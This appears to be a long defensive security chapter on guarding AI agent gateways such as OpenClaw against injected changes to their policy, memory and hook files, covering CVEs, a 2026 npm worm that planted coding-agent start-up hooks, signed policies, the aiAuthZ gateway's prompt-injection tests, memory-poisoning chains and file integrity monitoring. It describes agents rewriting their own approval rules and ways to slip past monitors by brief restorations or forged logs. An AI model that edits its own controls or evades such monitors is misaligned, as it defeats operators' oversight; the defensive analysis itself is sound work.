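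Wiz's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the flaw, describes the fix as a check that rejected a proposed configuration if either of two command-execution settings differed from the current one. The agent could still change nearly everything else. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) lists what was unguarded: the sandbox policy, the choice of plugins, the gateway's login and encryption settings, the routing of hooks, the MCP servers it connects to, and limits on network and file access. An attacker who can't turn approvals off can do as much damage by removing the sandbox or enabling a plugin that runs inside the gateway process. The developers extended the guard in version 2026.4.20, and the remaining gap was assigned CVE-2026-45001.

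The longer list was also incomplete. The developers maintained it by hand, and the config schema "outgrew that denylist" as other parts of the program gained settings, according to the advisory reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. An agent could still alter settings that affected command execution, proxies, credential forwarding, memory and the operator's policies, and its changes survived a restart. This flaw became CVE-2026-45006.

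In version 2026.4.23 the developers stopped extending the list of forbidden changes and replaced it with a short list of settings that an agent could change. The tool refused everything else. Programs gain settings all the time, and a developer will eventually forget to add one to the list. If the list is of forbidden changes, the agent can alter the missing setting, and nobody is likely to notice before a researcher or an attacker does. Leaving a setting off a list of permitted changes does much less harm, because the agent's request fails and a user complains.

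The permitted list covered a few prompt and model settings and "mention-gating", which controls whether somebody must mention the agent by name before it answers in a group chat. Even turning off mention-gating carries some risk, because an agent that answers every message in a group gives strangers more chances to inject instructions.

OpenClaw has since removed configuration writing from the `gateway` tool. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the agent now delegates these requests to a separate tool, which translates each one into one of a fixed set of operations and applies the permissions of the session that asked. Restricted sessions need a person's approval, but a session with Full Access, which can be the default, makes any permitted change without a prompt. An injected instruction in such a session may therefore again be able to change settings unseen. For agents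 that handle untrusted content, the documentation recommends denying four tools, including `gateway` and the scheduler. The delegation tool isn't among them, so operators should check whether such an agent has it.

None of these fixes stops an agent with an unrestricted shell from bypassing the tool and editing `openclaw.json` directly. OpenClaw watches the file and applies such edits automatically.

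### Start-up hooks planted by a worm

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of popular packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), the original report from the security company StepSecurity, attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. When a developer or a build server installed an infected package, the malware, a worm, stole the credentials it found on that machine, looked up which other packages it could publish with them, and released infected versions of those packages too.

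The attackers started with TanStack, a family of widely used web libraries, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. VentureBeat reports that this took six minutes and that the total after 48 hours was 403 malicious versions of 172 packages across npm and the Python registry PyPI. Silva, in *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, counted 373 versions of 169 packages on npm.

The worm also altered control files. It wrote a hook into the project's settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the malware ran at the start of every session. It added a similar task to the settings for the VS Code editor, so that the malware also ran whenever the developer opened the folder, and it installed a background service that survived a reboot. The coding agent ran the hook with all the developer's permissions before the model had read anything, so neither a cautious model nor a guard on the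 agent's tools would have stopped it.

Uninstalling the infected package leaves the hooks in place because the settings files belong to the project, not the package. The files can also be copied along with the project. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes another wave, which began with a package maintainer's stolen account. In that wave, a developer could infect their machine by copying an infected project and opening it in Claude Code.

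Kurmi recommends comparing both settings files with the versions in the project's history and restoring them, then deleting the planted scripts and the background service. Victims had to isolate the machine and copy its disk before revoking anything, because the worm created an npm access token whose description threatened to wipe the owner's computer if anyone revoked it, and the malware included a routine to do so.

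Checking signatures would not have exposed the compromised TanStack releases. They had valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which build system produced a package. The statements were true because the attackers ran their code inside TanStack's own release process. Kurmi writes that such an attestation confirms which pipeline produced the package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". The same limit applies to signed control files.

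### Separate accounts and file permissions

The simplest guard is to run the agent's tools under an account that cannot write to the control files. A careful arrangement uses three accounts: the operator's account owns the files, the gateway's account can only read them, and the tools' account cannot write to them and may not be able to read them either. In the example, the command's attempt to rewrite the policy file at 10:00:31 would fail with a "permission denied" error. The gateway has read-only access because plugins run inside it, and a malicious plugin could otherwise use the gateway's permissions to rewrite the file.

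Small mistakes undo this protection. On Linux, a folder's permissions normally determine who can delete or rename the files in it, so an agent that can write to the folder can replace a read-only file with its own. An agent whose account can get administrator rights without a password can ignore file permissions. The May worm used such rights on build servers to read secrets from another program's memory.

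Permissions also apply to whole files, and newer versions of OpenClaw store command approvals in the same database file as the audit ledger. An operator therefore can't make the approvals read-only for the gateway without doing the same to the ledger. Anyone who wants this protection needs a gateway that stores its policy separately from its working data.

### Read-only mounts

A sandbox shows a program only part of the machine's disk, and the operator can mount any folder in it as read-only. The kernel then refuses every write to that folder through the mount, regardless of who owns the files. This is stronger than file permissions because it doesn't depend on the operator setting each file's owner and mode correctly. It also applies to an administrator account inside the sandbox, unless the sandbox includes the right to change mounts.

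OpenClaw's sandbox offers three levels of access to the agent's workspace, the folder with its instruction and memory files. By default, sandboxed tools use a separate folder and cannot reach the workspace. The read-only level lets them read the workspace but disables the tools that write and edit files. The third level also allows writing. Operators can add other folders to the sandbox, and OpenClaw checks each against a list of forbidden locations, such as `/etc` and the folders that hold SSH and cloud keys. The documentation does not name `~/.openclaw` among these locations. An operator who adds that folder with write access would let the agent edit its own rules.

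The sandbox restricts tools, but the gateway and its plugins run outside it. To restrict those as well, an operator can run the whole gateway in a container and mount the policy file as read-only. Policy changes then have to come from outside the container, which is safer but means the owner can no longer change settings by chat.

### Signed policies and version numbers

Permissions and mounts try to keep the attacker from writing to the file. A signature makes the writing useless, because the gateway won't obey a policy that the operator hasn't signed. The procedure has five steps:

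1. The operator writes the policy and gives it the next version number, n.
2. On a machine that the agent cannot reach, the operator signs the policy and the number together with a private key.
3. The gateway reads the file into memory and checks the signature with the operator's public key.
4. It compares n with n_max, the highest version it has accepted so far, and refuses the file if n is lower.
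5. It loads the policy from the bytes it has just checked and, if n is higher than n_max, stores n as the new n_max.

As a rule, the gateway accepts a file if

Verify(public key, (n, policy), signature) = true and n ≥ n_max.

The version number blocks a return to an older file. Suppose the operator signed version 11 for a test in which commands ran without approval, then signed version 12, which turned approvals back on. If an attacker finds version 11 in a backup and reinstalls it, its signature is still valid, but a gateway that has recorded n_max = 12 rejects it. To restore the old settings, the operator signs them again as version 13.

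An attacker who can write to the stored n_max can lower it, and one who can replace the public key can sign their own policy. Both values need better protection than the policy. An administrator can own them, or the gateway can use a security chip with a counter that only goes up. Checking n_max doesn't stop an attacker from blocking new versions, but an expiry date inside the signed file limits how long the old version stays valid.

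#### Checking at every load

A signature protects the agent only if the gateway checks it each time it loads the policy. Since OpenClaw applies edits while running, a check at start-up alone would miss the edit at event 5. The gateway must also load the same bytes it checked. If it reopens the file after the check to read the settings, an attacker can swap the file in between.

When a check fails during a reload, the gateway can keep the last valid policy in memory and raise an alarm. When it fails at start-up, there is no earlier policy to keep, so the safe course is to run no tools. Anyone who can damage the file can then stop the agent, but that is better than letting them choose its rules.

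In the example, approvals would have stayed on at 10:00:31. The agent's later requests to read credentials and upload them would have needed a person's consent, unless the approval list already covered those requests. The background process could still have opened the credentials file directly, because a signed policy controls only what the gateway does.

One signature can cover many files if the operator signs a list of their names and hashes. The gateway then refuses altered files and any hook, skill or instruction file that isn't on the list. A coding agent that made this check would not have run the hooks planted in May. But teams share project settings and edit them often, so somebody would have to sign each change, and people who sign many changes a day stop reading them. Signatures also have the same limit as the TanStack attestations. If the signing machine is infected, or the operator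 signs whatever the agent drafts, a signature shows only that the operator's key approved the file.

OpenClaw's settings interface has a similar-looking check, but it guards against accidents. According to OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)*, a program that changes an existing configuration must send the hash of the version it started from, and the gateway rejects the change if the configuration has changed since. To prevent accidental deletions, the interface also refuses a partial update that would remove entries from a list, such as a list of permitted senders, unless the request names that list explicitly. An attacker with access to the interface can satisfy both rules by requesting the current hash and naming the list.

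### The policy's hash in the log

An investigator needs to know which policy was in force at a given moment, but the file on disk may no longer be the one the gateway used. The gateway can write a log entry whenever it starts or reloads its policy, recording the policy's version number, its hash and which key signed it. It should hash the bytes it loaded into memory rather than reread the file.

Logging the hash only at start-up would miss the change in the example, as would the session-start hash in Sharif's draft. If the hash were logged at every reload, the log would show `9c1e…`, then `47b0…` from 10:00:31, then `9c1e…` again from 10:01:05, so the investigator would know when the other policy was in force.

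An investigator can't tell from a hash what the other policy allowed, so the operator needs an off-host archive of every signed version to compare it against. If none matches, the policy was not one of the operator's. For a gateway that keeps its policy in a database, the hash should cover an export of the policy in a fixed format, because the database file changes with every log entry.

This measure gives an outside monitor a record to compare with the approved version while the agent is still running. It blocks nothing on its own, and its entries need the same off-host protection as the rest of the log.

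### Policy and keys on another machine

All the guards so far leave the policy on the machine where the agent works, and an intruder with administrator rights there can defeat them. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that holds the policy, the keys and the audit log on a separate machine for which the agent has no login. For each request it works as follows:

1. The user's own software attaches an HMAC to each message, computed with that user's secret key. The code covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number that works only once.
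2. The gateway rejects the message if its time is more than 300 seconds off, if the code is wrong or if the random number has appeared before. Otherwise it records the sender as the session's active user.
3. When the model requests a tool, the agent's software sends the request to the gateway with the identifier of that message.
4. The gateway checks whether the user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable (file paths, web addresses, recipients, amount of data) and whether the tool is within its rate limit. It denies any tool that the policy doesn't mention.
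5. It adds its decision to a hash-chained log and answers before the tool runs.

With this design, rewriting a policy file on the agent's machine achieves nothing, because the gateway never reads it. The planted instruction in the example might still succeed through the shell. The owner sent the message at 10:00:00, so the agent's next requests have the owner's role, and aiAuthZ's standard policy lets only owners use the shell. The path and address rules should stop the agent from reading keys with a file tool or uploading them with a web tool, but they don't examine what a shell command does. Kodathala acknowledges that when an injection acts under the active user's own authority, only the limits on that user's arguments and request rates restrain it.

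#### What the tests measured

Kodathala took eight attack scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which 20 researchers attacked live agents, and ran each five times on 15 models. A model counted as having attempted the attack if it requested the dangerous tool in any of the five runs. Of the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, Fable 5 refused every attack, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused 38%. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused half. In a further test with five models, some refused a harmful instruction in a short text but followed it when it was placed inside a long one.

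With aiAuthZ in place, none of the attempts reached a tool. Kodathala concedes that this follows from the set-up, in which the attacker was not the owner and the policy denied the dangerous tools to everyone else. The result is still useful because it was the same for all the models, however easily each was fooled.

A more informative test of the design used nine attacks from the same study. The full system blocked all of them, while a version that checked only the arguments of each request blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the real owner also needs, and rules about arguments cannot tell the two apart. Kodathala wrote the arguments-only version for this comparison and modelled it on a rival system, so the test shows what checking identity adds, but not how the rival would have performed.

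Kodathala measured how much the gateway reduced usefulness on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, using 20 combinations of task and attack in each condition. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. The table compares it with no defence and with spotlighting, a technique that marks untrusted text so the model can tell it from instructions.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
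|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

Both models resisted every attack without the gateway, so it could not lower the attack success rate. It did block seven requests that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new recipient. That single block lowered the completion rate from 100% to 80%, which suggests that the test had only about five ordinary tasks. The true drop in completion rate could therefore be well above or below 20 points. Kodathala notes that the list of recipients did all the blocking in this test, and that any gateway with the same list would have done as well.

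Evaluating the policy locally added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. However, the design is meant to use a separate machine, and sending a request to one usually takes longer than that. Kodathala compares the figure with a 53-millisecond median for a competitor that consults a cloud service, which is not a like-for-like comparison. Both delays are small compared with the 1.1 to 12.5 seconds the models took to respond.

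#### Ways around the gateway

aiAuthZ controls only the tools that go through it. When Kodathala connected it to two agent programs and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model performed the sensitive action with those and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies. A checking program scans the agent's configuration and reports overlapping tools. A stricter installation gives the agent no access to the host's files and no network route except through the gateway. In the strongest arrangement, the gateway holds all passwords and service keys and inserts them into a request only after approving it, so a tool that bypasses the gateway finds no long-lived secrets to steal.

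Kodathala also tried the system with OpenClaw, on a separate virtual machine. The gateway refused a shell request from a user who wasn't the owner, and the checking program failed a configuration that left the built-in tools on. Kodathala did not run a full destructive attack on an unprotected machine.

An intruder who takes over the gateway's machine or obtains a user's key defeats the whole design. Key theft is a practical problem for a personal gateway because Telegram doesn't attach aiAuthZ's codes to messages. The owner needs a separate program to add them, and if that program runs on the agent's machine, the agent may be able to read the key. Because aiAuthZ uses HMAC instead of signatures, its gateway could forge a message from any user, and a customer who distrusts the operator can't rely on its log. Like any hash chain, the log also needs an outside anchor to expose a full rewrite.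 aiAuthZ checks each request separately, so an agent can combine several permitted actions into a harmful one.

### Memory files

The guards above work for policy files, which an operator can lock, but they don't fit `MEMORY.md` and similar files, which the agent must write to in order to remember anything. A line in one of these memory files can influence the agent for months. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) searched the source code of three agent programs for places where an attacker could influence stored text that later reaches the model. They found 31, and the agent could write to all of them with its normal permissions. They therefore consider access control insufficient against these attacks, because the agent is allowed to take every step involved.

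They describe a lasting infection as three events in a fixed order:

W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃)

Here W is the writing of attacker-influenced text to a file f, R is a later reading of that file into the model's context, A is a high-risk action, and ≺ means "happens before". The file is harmless until the model reads it, so a defence can break the sequence at any of the three points. The paper's own defence seals the configuration files that never need to change, stops tainted text from returning to the model, and takes high-risk tools away from an agent that has had to read something untrusted. It also restricts what may enter trusted memory, a measure called typed memory promotion.

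An operator could build such promotion around two files. The agent writes proposed entries to a holding area, and a small program, which contains no language model, copies an entry to trusted memory only if it satisfies fixed rules. The agent can read trusted memory but not write to it. Each proposal has a type, a value and a record of what the model had read when it wrote the entry. The rules might treat four proposals like this:

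| Proposed entry | What the model had read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time zone: Europe/Paris | Only the owner's message | Promote it, because the type is known and the value is on a fixed list |
| Deadline for the report: 14 May | An email from a stranger | Hold it until the owner confirms |
| "Clean-up scripts no longer need approval" | A web page | Reject it, because no type of entry can grant permissions |
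| A one-page summary of today's research | Several web pages | Keep it in the holding area, because free text has no type to check |

The program has to use fixed rules because a model that judged the proposals could be misled by the same planted text as the model that wrote them. The program can't tell which sentence the model relied on, so it should also assume that anything in the context may have influenced the entry.

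Watching how an agent behaves after it gets a new memory is a poor substitute for these rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which a destructive rule lies dormant in shared memory for months, until an ordinary-looking email triggers it. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack of this kind up to 5 August 2026, although researchers and real incidents have demonstrated the parts separately. In a worked example with assumed numbers, infected text spreads between two groups of agents, with each generation of infections 1.092 times as large as the last. Isolating the agents and controlling what they store lowers that factor to 0.381, and the infection dies out.

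Promotion rules make an agent less useful, especially where memory is most valuable. Typed fields can hold dates and preferences, but they often can't hold what an assistant learns from a week of work, such as that a client dislikes phone calls or that one supplier's invoices are usually wrong. An agent that spends its day reading email and web pages will have untrusted text in its context nearly all the time, so almost every entry it proposes will need the owner's confirmation. An owner who gets twenty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. If the owner ignores them instead, the agent will keep forgetting what it learned.

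Zha and Wang report that their defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated and preserved legitimate workflows. How well it would preserve other workflows depends on the work, since a research assistant would lose much of what it had learned but a scheduling assistant would lose little. One compromise is to let the agent read unpromoted notes only in sessions where it has no shell, cannot access credentials and cannot send messages. The research assistant could still use its summaries to write a report, but the owner would have to send it.

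## Monitoring control files for unauthorised change

Guards on control files can fail, and some of the files must stay writable, so operators also need to detect changes. File integrity monitoring compares files with a baseline, a stored record of their approved state, and reports any differences. Administrators have used it on ordinary servers since the early 1990s.

### Recording a baseline

Most monitors follow the design of Tripwire, a free Unix program that first appeared in November 1992, after repeated break-ins had left administrators searching their machines for the intruders' back doors. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, set out a procedure that has changed little since:

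1. The administrator lists the files and folders to watch and, for each, the attributes that may change without a report.
2. The program records a hash of each file's contents, along with attributes such as size, owner, permissions and timestamps. These records form the baseline.
3. At a later time, the program examines the files again and compares them with the baseline.
4. It reports every file that somebody has added, deleted or changed.
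5. The administrator reviews each difference, then either approves it, which updates the baseline, or puts the old file back.

For an agent gateway, the monitoring list should include every kind of control file, from policy settings to scheduled jobs. It should also include the folders that hold them, because an attacker may add a file instead of changing one. The worm of May 2026 planted its start-up hook in the settings files of coding projects. If a project had no settings file beforehand, a monitor that watched only existing files would have missed the hook.

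The choice of hash also affects how easily an attacker can replace a file undetected. Kim and Spafford calculated that a workstation of the time could find a replacement for a system program with the same 16-bit checksum in 0.42 seconds, and one with the same 32-bit checksum in four hours. They found no accidental matches among 254,686 files with any of the 128-bit hashes they tried. One of those, MD5, is no longer safe, because an attacker can prepare two scripts with the same MD5 hash, get the harmless one approved and later swap in the other. *The AIDE manual*, by Lehti, Haber and colleagues, still includes MD5 in the standard rules for AIDE, an open-source successor to Tripwire. AIDE's release notes, reproduced in Debian's *NEWS* file, deprecate MD5 and SHA-1 and add SHA-3. Operators should write their own rules with SHA-256 or a newer hash.

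Attributes can reveal a change that the hash misses. A Linux file has a modification time, which its owner can set to any value, and a change time, which the kernel updates whenever anyone alters the file's contents or permissions. An ordinary account can't choose the change time. If the background process in the example restored the policy file carefully, a check at 10:02 might find this (the dates and size are invented):

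| Attribute | Baseline | At 10:02 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | `9c1e…` | `9c1e…` |
| Size | 2,310 bytes | 2,310 bytes |
| Modification time | 3 March, 09:12 | 3 March, 09:12 |
| Change time | 3 March, 09:12 | Today, 10:01:05 |

If someone alters a control file and restores it at 10:01:05, before the next check, a monitor that compares only hashes will report nothing. A monitor that compares change times will show that somebody touched the file then, but not what it contained before it was restored. For example, the sample report in Kim and Spafford's paper lists a file of trusted machines that differs from the baseline only in its two timestamps. An intruder with administrator rights can hide even the timestamp change by writing directly to the disk.

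### How often to scan

Suppose that a monitor scans every T seconds and that an attacker changes a file at a random moment between two scans. If the change is permanent, the next scan finds it after anything from 0 to T seconds, or T/2 on average. If the attacker reverses the change after d seconds, a comparison of hashes finds it only if a scan happens within those d seconds. When d is shorter than T, the probability of this is

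P(caught) = d / T.

A scan is certain to catch a change that lasts at least as long as the interval between scans (d ≥ T). The policy file in the example was altered for 34 seconds, so a scan every 300 seconds would catch the change with probability 34/300, or about 11%.

Common monitors scan much less often than that by default. Wazuh, an open-source security platform, scans every 12 hours, and OSSEC, the older project from which it grew, scans every six. Administrators can change Wazuh's interval. Wazuh's *Basic configuration options*, which lists the 12-hour default, gives an example of 15 minutes, and its *Monitoring files at specific intervals* uses five minutes.

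| Scan interval | Average time to find a lasting change | Chance of catching the 34-second change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 11% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 3.8% |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 0.16% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 0.08% |

Long intervals between scans make sense for a monitor that hashes a whole disk. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) describes two large sites that ran every available hash once an hour and found that one scan hadn't finished when the next began. A gateway's control files are mostly small text files, and a computer can hash a few dozen of them in milliseconds, so an agent's operator can scan them every few seconds.

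Even a scan every 30 seconds may be too slow for instruction files, which OpenClaw reads on the first turn of a new session. An attacker could alter `AGENTS.md` just before a session starts and restore it one second later. The scan would catch this about 3% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the schedule. An attacker who does can make the change just after one scan and reverse it before the next, which lowers the probability to zero. Some Tripwire administrators tried to prevent this by concealment, in one case by hiding the program behind a chain of three scripts. Kim and Spafford doubted that this was necessary, and thought that a visible monitor might put intruders off. Random scan times are a better answer. If the gaps between scans follow an exponential distribution with mean T, the probability becomes

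P(caught) = 1 − e^(−d/T),

which is 10.7% for the 34-second change and a mean of 300 seconds. That is slightly lower than with a fixed schedule, but the attacker can no longer pick a safe moment. The disadvantage is that a lasting change now goes unnoticed for T seconds on average instead of T/2.

### Event-based monitoring

A monitor can also register with the kernel for a notice whenever a file changes. On the example machine, it would receive one at 10:00:31, hash the policy file and get `47b0…`. After a second notice at 10:01:05, it would get `9c1e…`. Linux has several sources of such notices, and they differ most in whether they identify the process that changed the file.

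| Source | What it reports | Names the process | How events get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| inotify | The file and the kind of change | No | The queue overflows, or identical events merge |
| Linux audit system | The system call, account, program and result | Yes | The queue of records fills up |
| eBPF | Whatever the loaded program collects | Yes, if the program collects it | The buffer between the kernel and the monitor fills up |

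inotify is the simplest of these and needs no special rights. The Linux manual page *inotify(7)* states that it gives no information about the user or process that triggered an event, so an operator who received the notice at 10:00:31 couldn't tell from it whether the owner or the agent had edited the policy. The page also documents several gaps that matter for control files:

- A watch on a folder misses a change that somebody makes through a second name for the same file in another folder. A watch on the file itself covers this, but it follows the original file, and many editors save by putting a new file in its place. An operator needs both.
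- A watch on a folder doesn't extend to its subfolders. When somebody creates a new subfolder, files may already be in it before the monitor can add a watch, so the monitor has to scan it as well. A planted skill or hook could arrive this way.
- inotify doesn't report changes that a process makes through a memory-mapped file.
- When too many events arrive, the kernel drops the excess and adds an overflow notice. An attacker could cause this on purpose by creating thousands of files in a watched folder. The monitor should treat an overflow as an alarm and scan everything.

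The Linux audit system can identify who changed a file. An administrator sets a rule for the policy file, and the kernel then records the process number, program and account of each process that opens it for writing. It also records the account that originally logged in, which stays the same even if the user switches accounts. In the example, the investigator could match the process number in the first audit record with number 4127 in log entry 5. The audit record would not show what the process wrote. Wazuh's *Advanced configuration options* describes a "who-data" feature that adds the user and process to a report of a changed file. One of the feature's two Linux modes takes this information from the audit system. osquery, an open-source program that presents a machine's state as database tables, has two tables for file events. On Linux, `file_events` uses inotify and omits the process,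 while `process_file_events` uses the audit system and includes it.

An eBPF monitor can collect similar details with less overhead, though it may have blind spots like Agent-Warden's. Data loss under load depends on the tool, but eAudit and Nitro lost less than 5% of their data in stress tests by Zhao and colleagues. A monitor for a few dozen control files handles far fewer events and should lose fewer, but the documentation for AIDE, Wazuh and inotify doesn't give a measured loss rate.

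A timely notice can still leave poor evidence. The *File Integrity Module* in Elastic's Auditbeat monitor receives the notice before it reads the file and computes its hash. If the attacker has restored the original by then, the monitor records an event with the approved hash. A delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't have mattered in the example. The monitor should save a copy of the altered file as well as its hash.

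### Checking a file when a program opens it

By the time a monitor reports a bad file, the gateway may have acted on it. Because OpenClaw reloads its settings automatically, the gateway and the monitor would detect a change at about the same moment. Scanning the file just before the gateway reads it doesn't solve this, because an attacker can still change the file between the scan and the read. Linux has features that run the check in the kernel, so a program cannot read a file without triggering it.

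The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes a file when a program opens it, if the administrator's rules cover that file. In its measurement mode, it adds the hash to a list and uses it to update a register R in the machine's security chip:

R ← H(R, file hash)

Software can add to the chip's register but can't set it to a chosen value. Another machine can obtain a signed copy of the register's value from the chip and use it to check that nobody has removed anything from the list of measurements. Measurement doesn't prevent a changed file from being opened, but in appraisal mode the kernel compares the file's hash with a reference value stored alongside the file and refuses to open the file if they differ.

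The reference value can be a plain hash or a signature, but only a signature gives much protection against an agent. With a plain hash, the kernel stores a new hash as the reference whenever a program with write permission finishes changing the file. The second command in the example has that permission, so the altered policy would pass. If the file had a signature made on another machine, the command could still change the file, but the signature would no longer match and the gateway couldn't open the file. IMA's rules can select files by criteria such as owner, reader or file system, but not by path. The operator can instead put the control files on a separate small file system and require a signature for everything on it.

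The Extended Verification Module (EVM) uses an HMAC or a signature to protect the reference value and the file's owner and permissions. Without EVM, someone could remove the disk, edit a file on another machine and write a matching reference value.

The rules have to cover reading files as well as running them. Motara (2005), in *File Integrity Checking*, built a checker for Linux that stops unauthorised programs from running, and concluded that it closed off this route of attack with negligible computing overhead. But the gateway doesn't run an instruction file; it reads the file and passes the text to the model. A rule limited to programs would not stop `sh cleanup.sh` either, because the kernel runs `sh`, an approved program, and `sh` reads the script.

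IMA also leaves a small gap because it checks a file when a program opens it, and another process can write to the file while the program is still reading. The kernel can note the conflict in its list, but the read continues. fs-verity closes this gap by making the file permanently read-only and building a Merkle tree over its contents, usually in blocks of 4,096 bytes. The kernel checks each block against the tree whenever it reads the block from disk, and the read fails if they don't match. Someone with write access to the folder can still delete the file and put another in its place, so the gateway has to open the file, get the open file's root hash from the kernel and compare it with the approved value before reading. IMA can make this comparison for the gateway.

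dm-verity applies the same kind of tree to a whole disk partition. The machine receives the root hash when it starts, from a source that the operator trusts, and every later read has to agree with it. An attacker can't replace a single file, because the folders are part of the partition too. Android phones protect their system software in this way. The operator has to build a new disk image for every change, which is reasonable for the gateway program and its plugins but impractical for an approval list that changes every week.

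### Protecting the baseline and the monitor

An attacker who can rewrite the baseline can hide changes from the monitor. If the example machine had a monitor running under the owner's account, the second command could have changed the policy file and then recorded the new version as approved. Kim and Spafford recommend keeping the baseline on read-only media or a closely guarded server, and suggest taking the machine out of normal use while installing a new baseline. Lehti and colleagues extend this advice to the monitoring program and its configuration file, and want the medium connected only during a check. Otherwise an intruder could edit the configuration to make the program skip a folder, or read it to learn which folders the program already skips.

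If the agent has no administrator rights, the operator need only run the monitor under another account and make that account the sole owner of the baseline, the configuration and the program. An intruder with administrator rights can defeat this, and can also alter the kernel so that the monitor reads the approved file while the gateway reads a different one. The operator would then have to examine the disk from outside, for example from the host of a virtual machine.

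The monitor's reports need protection as well. On the same day in August 2025, AIDE's maintainer disclosed two flaws in how the program printed reports, both affecting versions up to 0.19.1. The first, *CVE-2025-54389* (von Haugwitz, 2025), let an attacker hide a file's line in a report shown on a terminal by putting control characters in the file's name. The total number of added files was still correct, but few people would have counted the lines in a long report. The second, *CVE-2025-54409* (von Haugwitz, 2025), let a local user crash AIDE while it was printing a report. An operator should therefore treat a missing or unfinished report as an alarm, just like a missed signal from a gateway to its log server.

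### soul-guardian

Prompt Security's *soul-guardian*, an add-on for OpenClaw, applies the Tripwire procedure to an agent's instruction files. It keeps approved copies of the files and compares their SHA-256 hashes with those of the current files. If `SOUL.md` or `AGENTS.md` has changed, it restores the approved copy and raises an alert. For five other files, including `USER.md` and `MEMORY.md`, it only raises an alert, and it ignores the daily notes in the `memory` folder. It saves a record of the differences and moves the altered copy to a quarantine folder, so restoration doesn't destroy the evidence.

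The default list omits `openclaw.json`, the approval list, hooks and skills, so soul-guardian would have missed the policy change in the example. If the operator could add the policy file to the list, the tool's watch mode would have caught the 34-second change because it checks every 30 seconds.

The recommended set-up is weaker than watch mode because it relies on the agent. The owner tells the agent to run the check and pass on any alerts by adding an instruction to `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file of tasks the agent carries out at regular intervals. An agent following planted instructions might do neither. An attacker could also delete the instruction. soul-guardian would raise an alert at its next check, but that check may never run if the instruction was the only thing that started it. Running the tool from the operating system's scheduler, which it also supports, avoids this dependence.

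Gen Agent Trust Hub's *soul-guardian* (2026), an outside security review, found another weakness in the alerts. They include raw text from the altered file without marking it as untrusted, and the agent reads them to pass them on. An attacker who plants an instruction in `USER.md` can therefore get it to the model through the resulting alert. A safer alert would contain only the file name and the hashes and go straight to the owner.

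Prompt Security acknowledges that the tool can't prove who made a change and can't protect the files from someone who controls both the workspace and the tool's own data folder. It recommends keeping that folder outside the workspace. This doesn't help against an agent with an unrestricted shell, which can write to any folder that belongs to the owner. Such an agent could also run the tool's `approve` command and give the approver's name as "user". Prompt Security describes the tool's log as hash-chained, but a process that can write to the whole log can recompute the chain.

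### A lockfile for coding agents

Software developers use a lockfile to record exactly which packages a project has installed. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) applies this idea to the instruction files of coding agents. A program called Rel(AI)Build fetches each file from a central registry, compares its SHA-256 hash with the registry's value and stops the installation if they differ. It then lists the installed files in a lockfile and adds an HMAC to the lockfile.

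By default, the key for the stamp comes from the lockfile's path on the machine. Madatha acknowledges that any program running under the user's account, including the agent, can read this key and could use it to stamp a forged lockfile. The stamp therefore detects accidents, such as a bad merge, but not attacks. An organisation could instead use a signing key held elsewhere, but the program doesn't yet support one.

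The paper also describes the program's audit log as hash-chained and compares it with Certificate Transparency. The published procedure does something weaker. Each line contains a time, an action, a user, a folder and some details, followed by the first 16 characters of a hash of that line alone. The checker recomputes each line's hash separately:

stored value of line i = first 16 characters of H(line i)

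In a true chain, the input would also include the hash of line i−1. Without it, nothing connects the lines.

| Change | Separate line hashes | Hash chain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a line, leave its hash | Detected | Detected |
| Edit a line and recompute its hash | Missed | Detected, unless the attacker recomputes all later hashes |
| Delete a line from the middle | Missed | Detected, unless the attacker recomputes all later hashes |
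| Swap two lines | Missed | Detected, unless the attacker recomputes all later hashes |

If the example gateway used this format, the background process could delete entry 5 and every remaining line would still pass the check. The program's code may differ from the published procedure, but anyone relying on the log should test it by deleting a line.

Madatha tampered with ten registry files, and the installation check detected all ten. The paper states that this shows only that a hash check detects a changed hash, not how well the system works in practice. The check runs only at installation, so it would not detect an agent's later edits to an installed file.

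### False alarms

Most changes to a monitored file are legitimate. By early 1994, Kim and Spafford had heard of at least seven cases in which Tripwire had revealed an intruder, and dozens in which it had revealed unannounced changes by colleagues. Some administrators found hundreds of altered programs before learning that a co-worker was responsible. These counts come from voluntary reports by users across thousands of sites, so they don't measure detection or false-alarm rates. There appear to be no published rates for agents' control files.

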